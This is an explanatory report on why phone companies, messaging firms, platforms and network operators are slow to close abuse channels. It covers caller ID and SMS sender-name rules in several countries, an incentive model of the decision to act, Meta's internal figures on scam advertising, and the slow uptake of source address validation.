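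The older circuits would remain the weak point under these proposals, because a call that arrived over one would get a C and be passed along whatever number it showed. The FCC asked whether blocking unsigned internet calls might lead dishonest companies to stop using internet links. In April 2025 it separately proposed requiring some form of authentication on the older circuits. Without that requirement, the blocking rule could move false-number calls onto them.

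The FCC's discussion of costs and benefits is thin. It cites $948 million in phone fraud losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission for 2024. It also cites a survey by Hiya, a call-protection company, in which 15% of respondents had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, with an average loss of $682. If those figures held for all of the roughly 260 million American adults, the total would be about $27 billion, or 28 times the reported losses. The true loss is probably somewhere between the two, but the FCC did not estimate it or how much of it the new rules would prevent. Instead, it asked the public how to measure the benefits.

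The FCC expects the rules to place little burden on companies that already take their duties seriously. This is almost true by definition, since the other companies are the ones that would have to change. The FCC acknowledged that phone companies might lose revenue if there were fewer calls, but it expects them to recover the money as people come to trust their phones again. The rules would take effect no sooner than 12 months after the FCC published them in final form.

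### Blocking at the border

The United Kingdom has tried a simpler method that doesn't depend on signatures. Since May 2023 its regulator, Ofcom, has expected phone companies to block most calls from abroad that show a British landline number, because they can be fairly sure the number is false. BT, one of the largest British phone companies, reported in 2024 that its blocking had stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month, though this figure doesn't measure how much less money people lost. Ofcom's rule initially left out mobile numbers because British customers can legitimately show them when calling home from abroad.

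In the US, by contrast, the company that brings in a foreign call showing a US number has to sign it with a C, and the call can continue. Blocking such calls might help, but probably less than it did in Britain. About half of the industry's traces led to a foreign origin in 2020, but fewer than a tenth did by 2025. These figures rely on what phone companies report about themselves, and some that claim to be American appear to operate from overseas. The American Bankers Association's consultant found that illegal callers typically set up a phone company in the US to start the call, then connect whoever answers to a scammer abroad. Such a call never crosses the border with a false number, so a rule like Ofcom's would not stop it.

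## Why can text messages still carry a false sender name?

A text from a bank usually shows the bank's name in place of a phone number. The sender, or a company working for the sender, types in that name, and in many countries neither has to prove a right to use it. Singapore, Ireland and Australia now make businesses register the names they use. In the UK, Ofcom considered a register but decided in July 2026 to rely on checks by companies instead.

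### How a fake joins a real conversation

Such a name is called an alphanumeric sender ID, a short string of letters and digits such as "ATO" for the Australian Taxation Office. According to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register*, a guide for phone companies from the Australian communications regulator, a phone puts all messages with the same sender ID into one thread. If a scammer uses a bank's sender ID, the fake message appears directly below the bank's real payment alerts.

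A familiar name matters to recipients. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026), which sets out the July decision, cites a survey in which 44% of phone users consider whether a message names a company when judging if it is genuine.

Some scam texts don't need a false sender name. In the "Hi Mum" scam, the scammer pretends to be a son or daughter with a new phone, so an unfamiliar number fits the story. Scammers typically send these texts from SIM farms, devices that hold tens or hundreds of SIM cards, so controls on sender names don't stop the texts.

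### Where nobody checks

Business texts usually pass through several companies. A clinic might send appointment reminders through a messaging company, which passes them to an aggregator, a wholesaler that combines traffic from many customers. The texts may go through several aggregators, the last of which has a contract with the mobile operator that delivers them. In May 2024 more than 30 aggregators had a direct connection to a British operator. At least 500 other companies were sending messages to them in February 2025, and Ofcom expects the true number to be significantly higher because it asked only nine aggregators.

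A scammer who wants to text people as "HMRC", the British tax authority, can find a messaging company with weak checks, sign up with a real firm's details and type "HMRC" in the sender field. The messaging company sends the texts to an aggregator, which treats them as traffic from a business partner and passes them to a mobile operator that doesn't know the scammer either. Ofcom found that operators don't routinely deal with business senders, and that operators and aggregators typically don't require the companies below them to check who those senders are. Some operators don't run their scam filters on business texts, so millions of messages reach their customers without any check.

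Many operators and aggregators keep lists of protected names, though some lists mainly cover the company's own brands. The Mobile Ecosystem Forum (MEF), a trade body, runs a voluntary British register that brands pay to join. It contains more than 700 genuine names and over 3,750 blocked variants of them.

These lists can't stop a scammer who invents a sender name. Ofcom examined 4,000 texts that the public had reported as suspicious and found 137 scams with a sender name. About 65% of those names were invented or obscure, and about 30% of the named texts in its analysis seemed to imitate a real brand. Ofcom concluded that the lists were helping the brands on them.

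### Singapore's register

Singapore began a small trial of a register of sender names in August 2021. Its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2022), says a "surge in scams using SMS" led it to bring forward a voluntary register to March 2022. Companies in the scheme blocked texts that used a registered name without permission. By August 2022, more than 120 organisations had joined.

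Reported cases of SMS scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to Mobile World Live. But the register was voluntary and protected only the names on it, so scammers could still use the name of an organisation that hadn't joined, or make one up. IMDA therefore proposed that every organisation using a sender name should register.

That rule took effect on 31 January 2023. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) told the public that texts from unregistered senders would be labelled "Likely-SCAM", and compared this to a spam folder. The number of registered merchants rose from 198 in October 2022, when IMDA announced the rule, to nearly 4,000 in December 2023. IMDA reported that SMS scam cases fell by 70% in the three months after the rule began.

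Both falls are large, but the register probably wasn't the only cause. The first comparison starts during the surge that prompted the register, and cases might have dropped from that peak anyway. The second follows the introduction of filters that scan texts for malicious links, which the main phone companies began using from 31 October 2022, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023* (2022). News reports have also confused the two figures. ISPreview's *Ofcom Rejected More Effective Method of Blocking UK Messaging Scams* (2026) attributes the 64% fall to the "Likely-SCAM" label, which was introduced seven months after the period ended.

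The share of UK mobile users who reported a suspicious text in the previous three months fell from 75% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 40% in 2026, without a compulsory register. Ofcom suggests that better blocking or the declining use of texts may explain the fall, so some of Singapore's improvement might also have come from filtering alone. The two declines aren't directly comparable, though, because the UK survey counts people who noticed a suspicious text, while Singapore counts reported crimes.

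IMDA meant the "Likely-SCAM" label to last only about six months, after which phone companies were to block unregistered names, according to its *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime*. But an undated government page, Smart Nation's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, still describes labelling as the rule. Using labels instead of blocking matters if people ignore the labels. Marketech APAC reported a survey in Singapore in which 36% of millennials were willing to click suspicious links in texts with this label, compared with 8% of people aged 18 to 24. The exact figures are doubtful because the gap between neighbouring age groups is so wide, but the label clearly doesn't stop everybody.

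The rule largely closed the channel it addressed, about 17 months after the trial in August 2021. An ordinary user's phone no longer shows an unregistered sender name. But scammers can still take over a registered sender's account, and criminals also use "SMS blasters", false base stations whose messages can bypass the protections in operators' networks.

### Where the scammers went

SMS scams fell, but closing that route evidently didn't reduce the total number of scams. The Singapore Police Force (2023) recorded 22,339 scam cases in the first half of 2023, up 64.5% on a year earlier, although total losses fell by 2.2% to S$334.5 million. Many of the young victims had fallen for fake jobs or online sales. These figures don't show that the same criminals switched methods.

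The evidence that scammers switched to other messaging services is clearer. Apple's iMessage and the newer internet messages in Google Messages appear in the same app as ordinary texts, but they don't pass through the register. Account holders can choose a profile name, and police found scammers using names that belonged to registered organisations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) reports more than 120 cases of scammers impersonating the postal company SingPost.

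Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies had sent texts under the single name "gov.sg" so that people could recognise them. This added to the danger, because people who had learned to trust that name might also trust it in an iMessage, where the government never used it.

On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts from displaying names that imitate government agencies, or to filter messages from those accounts. The companies also had to hide the profile names of unknown senders or make them less prominent than their phone numbers. They had until 30 November, and both said they would comply. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse carries a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each further day.

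The orders protect the names of government agencies, while SingPost and other companies get only the weaker protection of less prominent profile names. Scam cases in Singapore fell by 27.6% in 2025, to 37,308, but cases of people impersonating government officials rose by 123.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Some of those impersonators may have used phone calls or other means, so the rise can't be attributed to messaging apps alone.

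### Australia and Ireland

Australian organisations could start registering sender names on 30 November 2025 through their phone or messaging company, which must confirm that they have a legitimate reason to use the name, such as a matching business name or trademark. Since 1 July 2026, phone companies have had to replace every unregistered name with "Unverified". ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* gives the court-ordered penalty as up to A$250,000 for each breach.

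The rules also bar messaging companies that haven't been approved to join the scheme from sending or passing on any text with a sender name. A scammer therefore can't get around the register by using a careless wholesaler unless that wholesaler has been approved.

Australia labels texts from unregistered senders instead of blocking them, and it has set no deadline for businesses to register. The regulator wants to give legitimate senders time, and acknowledges that an "Unverified" text may come from one of them. All such texts go into a single thread, so a real reminder from a dentist can appear beside a scam text posing as a bank. If many honest businesses stay unregistered, people will get used to finding real messages there and take the label less seriously. Singapore's label, "Likely-SCAM", is a stronger warning and gives honest businesses more reason to register.

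The regulator doesn't appear to have published figures on scams since the launch. Even with figures, it would be hard to separate the label's effect from ordinary variation after only five months.

Ireland started a year earlier, on 3 July 2025, with the label "Likely Scam". According to *ComReg Sender ID Registry*, a notice from the mobile operator Three to its business customers, the Irish regulator planned to move to full blocking in 2026.

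### Ofcom's case against a register

Britain had a register before any of these countries. The MEF's voluntary scheme began as a trial in 2019, supported by the National Cyber Security Centre and the trade bodies for banks and mobile operators. The industry therefore knew about false sender names by the end of 2019, so the British delay is at least six years and 11 months so far.

In its July 2026 decision, Ofcom accepted that a compulsory register could work and could be particularly effective against the impersonation of brands. It gave two main reasons for not creating one "at this time". First, the cost of setting up and running it would be passed on to businesses and eventually their customers. Small firms would have to register even though scammers are unlikely to impersonate them. Second, Ofcom believes less burdensome rules can achieve its aim.

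Under those rules, which take effect on 15 July 2027, a company that signs up a business sender must check its identity and ask what it wants to send. It must then check that any new sender name fits that business. A customer that claims to be a restaurant, for example, shouldn't be able to send texts under a delivery company's name. Operators must keep policies on protected names, vague names such as "Urgent", and special characters that imitate letters. Companies further along the chain must satisfy themselves that someone has done the checks.

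Responses to Ofcom's consultation were split. BT called a register expensive and burdensome. The MEF, which runs the voluntary alternative and so has an interest in the outcome, thought a register run by a regulator would be slow to build. The consumer organisation Which? asked for a compulsory register and pointed out that Australia's costs less than 1% of the industry's annual revenue. Twilio, a large messaging company, also wanted a central register, warning that scammers can look for the gaps if each operator protects a different set of names.

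Ofcom's concern for small firms is reasonable, but its own evidence weakens it. Most of the names in its sample of scam texts were invented or obscure. A list of famous brands doesn't help against those, but a complete register would, because invented names wouldn't be on it. Small firms will have to go through identity checks under Ofcom's rules anyway, so a register would add only the registration itself and any fee. When Ofcom gave its reasons, it didn't estimate that burden or discuss the fall in Singapore's cases.

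The rules also leave out sender names already in use. VodafoneThree, a mobile operator, objected that auditing them would be unworkable because there are so many business senders. Ofcom agreed that an audit would be a significant burden and accepted "some risk" in leaving these names alone. It expects ongoing traffic checks to catch many fakes.

### Why the countries chose differently

| Country | Rule on sender names | In force from | Text with an unregistered name | Reported result |
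|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Compulsory register | 31 January 2023 | Labelled "Likely-SCAM" | SMS scam cases down 70% in three months |
| Ireland | Compulsory register | 3 July 2025 | Labelled "Likely Scam", with blocking planned | No figure |
| Australia | Compulsory register | 1 July 2026 | Labelled "Unverified" | No figure yet |
| UK | Companies check new names | 15 July 2027 | No compulsory register | Not yet in force |

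The size of the loss may explain part of the difference. Singapore's reported losses from all scams were S$342.1 million in the first half of 2022, just before it made registration compulsory. That is about S$60 per resident in six months. British fraud losses were £1.28 billion in the whole of 2025, or about £19 per person. The totals don't cover exactly the same crimes, but Singapore's loss per person was several times as high.

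Ofcom also attributes only about £50 million a year of the British losses to text messages. This is a rough estimate. Ofcom started from £107 million lost to scams that began with a call or text and in which the victim made the payment. It scaled this up to about £240 million to include payments the victim didn't authorise, then used a crime survey to divide the total between calls and texts. In the three most recent surveys, call scams outnumbered text scams by between three and ten to one. Depending on the ratio, the loss from texts could be anywhere from about £22 million to £60 million. Even £60 million is less than 5% of all fraud losses, which makes it harder to justify a new national system for texts alone.

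In 2022, IMDA blamed false sender names on the number of names with no registered owner, so it required every name to have one. Ofcom instead blamed uneven checks among companies, so it set a minimum standard for those checks.

Countries much larger than Singapore have introduced registers, although the number of companies involved is often given as an obstacle. Britain certainly has far more business senders than Singapore, but Australia is several times larger than Singapore and has introduced a register. India, which ISPreview lists among the countries with compulsory registration, is much larger than Britain. A long chain of companies is arguably a reason to have a register, because an operator can compare a name with one list however many firms have handled the message. Without the list, the operator relies on the least careful of at least 500 companies, and on its own willingness to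 punish partners that pass on bad traffic. Of nine operators that Ofcom questioned, three had penalised an aggregator in the year to February 2025.

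## Who bears the cost of abuse, and who would pay to stop it?

A British mobile operator that cuts off a careless aggregator loses the aggregator's fees. The people it spares from scam texts never learn of it and pay the operator nothing extra. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it an externality. The economic explanation for long delays is that the company decides whether to close an abuse channel, while its users and other outsiders bear most of the harm.

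### A rule for closing a channel

Suppose a company considers only its own money. It will close a channel when:

*own losses + expected penalties > engineering cost + lost business*

Own losses are what the abuse costs the company, such as support calls and customers who leave. Expected penalties are the size of a fine or court award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Engineering cost covers building and running the fix. Lost business is the revenue the company loses when the fix blocks honest use, plus any money it earns from the abusers. Victims' losses count in the rule only if they also cost the company money, for example because victims leave, sue or have a legal right to a refund.

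Take the imaginary photo service again, where scammers fill strangers' albums with fake prize notices. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| If the company closes the channel | For the company | For everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Victims avoid losses | 0 | $40 million |
| Company avoids its own losses | $2 million | $2 million |
| Company avoids a 5% chance of a $20 million fine | $1 million | 0 |
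| **Total gain** | **$3 million** | **$42 million** |
| Engineering | $4 million | $4 million |
| Company loses honest business | $6 million | $6 million |
| Honest users lose a convenience | 0 | $5 million |
| **Total cost** | **$10 million** | **$15 million** |

Closing the channel would leave society as a whole $27 million better off but the company $7 million worse off, so its managers may leave it open even if they know about every victim. The right-hand column leaves out the fine because it only moves money from the company to the government.

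The rule doesn't depend on how long the company has known about the abuse, so if the figures stay the same, the company has as little reason to act in the tenth year as in the first. The delay ends only when a figure changes. Cheaper engineering wouldn't be enough, because even if the engineering were free, the fix would cost $6 million in lost business and save only $3 million. A 50% chance of the fine would be enough to make the company act, since it would raise the expected penalty to $10 million and the total gain from the fix to $12 million. So would a law that made the company refund a quarter of victims' losses, or a scandal that drove away customers worth another $8 million.

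### Where the argument comes from

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that computer security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and they had much less fraud.

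Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the networks where the traffic starts, which could then pressure their customers.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) surveys the field that grew out of this argument. A later paper by the same pair, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), adds that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers earn little by improving it. This helps explain why a platform's own losses can stay small, because few people will leave a service over its handling of scams if they can't tell whether its rivals do better.

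Users could in theory make up for this by protecting themselves, but Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that they are often right not to bother. He calculated that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for phishing, that time would be worth about 100 times all losses from phishing. The same reasoning applies to optional settings. If a billion people each spent five minutes finding and changing a calendar setting, that would take about 83 million hours. A company that offers an option instead of changing the default avoids losing business and leaves its users to spend that time.

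In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants who hired them took in only about $200 million worldwide, so each dollar of their revenue cost other people about $100. Abuse that does this much damage may therefore be barely profitable, and a modest increase in spammers' costs might stop a lot of it. But no single recipient loses enough to justify paying for that increase.

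### Meta's figures on scam advertising

A company's internal figures are the best test of the rule, but they rarely become public. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series. Anyone with a user account can buy most kinds of ads on Meta's platforms, and opening an account takes little more than a name and a birth date. This is an abuse channel like the open calendar, but Meta earns money from every scam ad it shows, while Google earns nothing from a fake calendar event.

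Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day. Several of its estimates fit the terms of the rule, if closing the channel means checking every advertiser's identity. Those checks wouldn't stop every scam ad, but Meta's staff recognised that they would reduce the number.

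| Term in the rule | Meta's internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Own losses | No figure reported |
| Expected penalties | Up to $1 billion |
| Engineering cost | About $2 billion |
| Lost business | Up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion at the 2024 level |

On these figures, verification would cost Meta up to $9.9 billion in the first year and save it at most $1 billion in penalties. The cost to society would be smaller, because some of the lost revenue would come from scammers, who pay for their ads partly with victims' money.

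Meta's staff made a similar comparison in a November 2024 document. They put revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads at $3.5 billion every six months and judged that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy.

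In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion, and the limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience in China suggests that engineering wasn't the main obstacle. Advertisers there spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies whose accounts were running many of the banned ads, a colleague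 replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the team had always been temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

Meta disputes the 10% figure as well. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. In early 2026 Rima Amin, a Meta security manager, said that real scams "might" have made up 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). Even that share is about $5 billion to $7 billion, at least five times the largest penalty Meta expected. Meta also argues that scams cost it money. David Agranovich, a Meta director, told reporters in March 2026 that scams undermine trust in the company and in advertising, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Such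 losses belong in the own-losses term, and the claim could well be true, but without a figure outsiders can't tell whether the losses come near $9 billion.

### How Taiwan changed the calculation

Taiwan provides the clearest evidence that Meta responds to these terms. In 2023 Taiwan required social media companies to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators were still unhappy with its progress months later. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

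Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Verification probably caused only part of the drop, because Taiwan also scans Meta's ads with its own AI system and runs a public reporting portal. Meta's own tests in markets with compulsory verification showed an immediate reduction of up to 29%. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in fines from Meta in 2025, so the threat of fines had a much larger effect than the fines themselves.

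When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed the ads more often to people in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. The rules therefore shifted some of the harm from people in Taiwan to people elsewhere, who had no say in them.

A company can also reduce its expected penalties by making abuse harder for regulators to find. In 2024 Meta feared Japan would make verification compulsory. Its staff worked out which search terms people in Japan used to look for scams in its public ad library, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Japan did not impose the requirement, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries. Stone said the deletions were not misleading because they also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But deleting the ads that regulators are likely to find makes the remaining problem look smaller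 than it is.

### Pressure on Meta in 2026

Several of these terms may have changed in 2026. Meta said in March that it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also wanted verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. It said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as local ice cream shops. US senators had introduced a bill in February that would require social media companies to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers, so Meta may have been trying to act before a law required it to.

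Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads on 22 October, the first US state to do so. Santa Clara County, California, had brought a similar suit in May. Rhode Island wants civil penalties, refunds for consumers and for Meta to surrender its gains. Meta calls the suit unfounded. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, note that a day earlier a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about misleading consumers on privacy. Scam cases may end differently, but next to that award, $1 billion looks like a low estimate of the risk.

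How likely Meta is to pay depends partly on Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group that is also suing Meta, argues that the law doesn't give the company sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta helped create and refine the fraudulent ads, which would make it harder for Meta to blame other people for them. Horwitz saw something similar when he placed test ads promising a 10% weekly return. Meta's system offered ten AI-generated versions, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

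On 3 December the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had probably broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission found millions of these ads, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. It suggested verifying advertisers as one remedy. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

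If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.9 billion at the 2024 level. The maximum fine in this one jurisdiction would equal Meta's own highest estimate of the first-year cost of verifying every advertiser in the world. The Commission may well impose much less, or nothing.

### Networks that let forged packets out

Meta makes money from its abuse channel, so it might be an extreme case. Internet providers earn almost nothing from theirs, and many still leave it open. A machine that sends a packet of data over the internet writes the return address on it, and can write a false one. An attacker can send small requests to many public servers using the victim's address, and the servers then flood the victim with much larger replies. *Your Router is My Prober* (2022) mentions a 2020 attack of this type on Amazon's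 cloud service that reached 2.3 terabits per second.

The remedy, source address validation, dates from 2000. Before a packet leaves a network, the operator's equipment checks that the sender's address belongs there, and discards the packet if it doesn't. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the operator pays for this while the rest of the internet benefits. The operator also risks blocking legitimate traffic. For example, a business connected to two providers may send packets through one of them with addresses that belong to the other.

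This is also a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only a few careless networks. Suppose 250 of 1,000 networks let forged packets out. If one of them starts checking, attackers can still use the other 249, so nobody is noticeably safer. An operator that considers only its own money won't pay for checking, and even a public-spirited one may wonder whether it is worth doing alone. Phone companies face the same problem, since a scammer needs only one company that will sign a false number.

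Measured adoption has hardly changed in more than a decade. The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate that about 25% of networks allowed forged packets out. It came from a project, now run by the California research centre CAIDA, in which volunteers install a program that tries to send forged packets from their own connection. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* reports that 202 of 777 networks (26%) let at least some out in the year to November 2026. This count excludes tests from behind home routers and similar devices, which can block forged packets themselves. The volunteers aren't a random sample, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

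Information alone has had little effect. *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes the CAIDA project's efforts to get operators to fix their networks. Operators had fixed 352 address blocks, but about ten times as many were still open, and 21% had been open for more than six months. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of different ways of notifying operators, none of which led to significantly more adoption than in the control group. The rule predicts this result, because notifying operators doesn't change what the fix costs or who benefits.

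CAIDA's monthly reports to operators' mailing lists also name networks that let forged packets out. *Source Address Validation* (2023) suggests that this publicity may strengthen the incentive to act, since customers and other networks can see who is at fault. Any effect is slow. According to CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), the project first received forged packets from a network called ACS-INTERNET in September 2016 and was still receiving them nine years later. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed by 12 March 2026. The remedy was already 16 years old when the tests first caught the network, which then took nearly nine and a half years to adopt it.

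MANRS, a voluntary scheme, recommends source address validation to its members but doesn't require it. Only 1.6% of networks take part, according to *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Where the explanation fails

A company's incentive to stop abuse depends less on how much victims lose than on whether they blame the company and have somewhere better to go. Email companies spend heavily on spam filters, even though recipients bear most of the harm. Without filters, users would find spam in their inboxes every day and blame the company, which would lose many of them to rivals with better filters. Calendar spam is rarer, and few people would give up their email account over it. That may be why Google's systems could send a fake meeting's email to the spam folder and still put the event on the calendar. Customers can't escape false caller numbers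 by changing phone companies, because the calls reach every company's customers.

The rule can explain spam filters, but it doesn't explain as well why some companies fail to protect themselves. A network can also check incoming packets and discard those that falsely claim to come from inside it. This protects the network itself, so the operator gets much of the benefit. Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020) scanned the internet for *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* and found 32,673 networks that let such packets in. According to *Your Router is My Prober*, several studies have found that networks lack this check more often than the outbound one. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can test the inbound check from anywhere but usually need a machine inside the network to test the outbound one. Still, an externality can't explain why so many operators leave their own networks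 exposed. Some may not know about the problem, or may have nobody whose job it is to fix it.

Google's treatment of advertisers is also difficult to square with the rule. Google depends on advertising as Meta does, but it announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. The rule still fits if Google had less to lose than Meta. A Meta review in April 2025 gives this some support, as it concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. But nobody outside Google knows its figures, and anyone who chooses the figures afterwards can make the rule fit any decision. The rule can be tested only where a company wrote down its estimates beforehand, as Meta did.

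The rule also assumes that a company weighs costs and benefits as a single decision-maker. Meta's policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, partly so that the company could set its own terms before lawmakers did. Meta postponed and then cancelled the announcement, for reasons that aren't in the documents. Its safety staff wanted to check with colleagues responsible for ad growth before closing even a small group of abusive Chinese accounts.

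Companies may also misjudge how much abuse costs them. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem of bad user experience. By early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, although its staff had warned that impersonation could drive advertisers away.

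## Why do companies fix some flaws in weeks and leave others for years?

Google usually fixes a security flaw in its Chrome browser about six weeks after someone outside the company reports it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of how AI is changing vulnerability research, measured the time from report to fix in Chrome's public bug tracker. The median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Yet Google still keeps Google Calendar's open default, more than seven years after it acknowledged calendar spam.

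The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a median time to fix can include only reports that ended in a fix. If Google replies that a feature is meant to behave that way, the median excludes the report, however long the behaviour lasts. The Chrome figure is good evidence of how fast Google fixes the flaws it accepts, but it doesn't show how often Google accepts a report.

Companies fix some flaws faster partly because the fix loses them no business. When Google corrects a browser flaw, for example, honest users lose nothing. The way companies divide up the work probably explains some of the difference too, but the evidence is thin because outsiders see little except companies' replies to researchers and have to infer what happened inside the company.

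### Who handles the report

A report of a security flaw normally goes to a security team, which triages it by checking whether the flaw is real and rating its severity, then passes it to the engineers responsible for the code. For example, Tenable reported a flaw to Google on 20 June 2025, and Google rated it S1, for high severity, on 1 July (Tenable, 2025). Google paid a reward in August, estimated that the fix would take about eight weeks to reach users, and marked the flaw as fixed on 2 October. The fix took 104 days, much longer than Chrome's median, but during that time the flaw had a rating, a team working on it and a date on which Tenable would publish.

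Even then, the security team depends on the people who run the product. In another case, Tenable reported a flaw in October 2024 and Google confirmed it nine days later. In January 2025, 82 days after the report, Google told Tenable that the people responsible for the product had been debating which changes to make.

When outsiders abuse a feature that works as designed, the company first has to decide whether to change it. That decision probably belongs to the product team. If the company judges that team by how many people use the product, a safer default can count against the team, because some users will miss genuine invitations. Those figures don't show how many people were scammed. For Google Calendar this is an inference, because the targets Google sets its calendar team aren't public. Meta's internal documents give more direct evidence. They show that its safety staff wanted to consult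 colleagues responsible for ad growth before closing abusive accounts.

An abuse channel that crosses two products may have no single owner. In calendar spam, the email filter can correctly put the invitation in the spam folder while the calendar correctly adds the event, so each team can reasonably believe its own part works. Keeping the event off the calendar requires one team to act on the other's judgment.

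It is even harder to settle who should fix a flaw when it involves products from different companies. WhatsApp lets people join a group through a web link, and Google Search listed many of these links. Anyone who found one could join the group and see the phone numbers of up to 256 members. DW's *WhatsApp security* reports that a computer scientist told WhatsApp in 2016 about phone numbers in Google's results, and that another researcher reported the problem to Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, in November 2019. Facebook replied that leaving the links open to anyone was "an intentional product decision". WhatsApp could have changed the links and Google could have stopped listing them, but each could also regard its own product as working normally.

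### "Working as intended"

A security team can close a report by deciding that the product works as intended. The team may be right that there is no flaw, but that doesn't settle whether the product should change.

Some of these decisions are standing policy. Google's main reward program generally excludes redirects, which are links that start at a trusted address and forward the visitor elsewhere. Google believes that people should rely on the browser's address bar, and that the benefits of a few closely monitored redirects outweigh the risks. In 2016 the security analyst Aidan Woods reported that scammers could use a redirect on Google's login page for phishing. He filed three reports, in case Google had misunderstood him, and Google closed all three, according to iTnews' *Google refuses to address login page security flaw*.

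A drawback of this policy is that people often decide whether to trust a link before they click it, but the address bar shows the destination only after they arrive. One 2026 calendar campaign benefited from this by using a google.com link.

Different parts of a company can also give different answers. Lyons (2026), in *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!'*, reported in The Register on a flaw that Justin O'Leary found in Config Connector. This add-on lets customers manage their Google Cloud resources through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Config Connector acts through its own account, which may have much broader powers than the person giving it instructions. The flaw was that it didn't check whether that person had the right to make the change they asked for. If a customer had given the account enough power, an ordinary Kubernetes user could take control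 of the customer's whole Google Cloud organisation.

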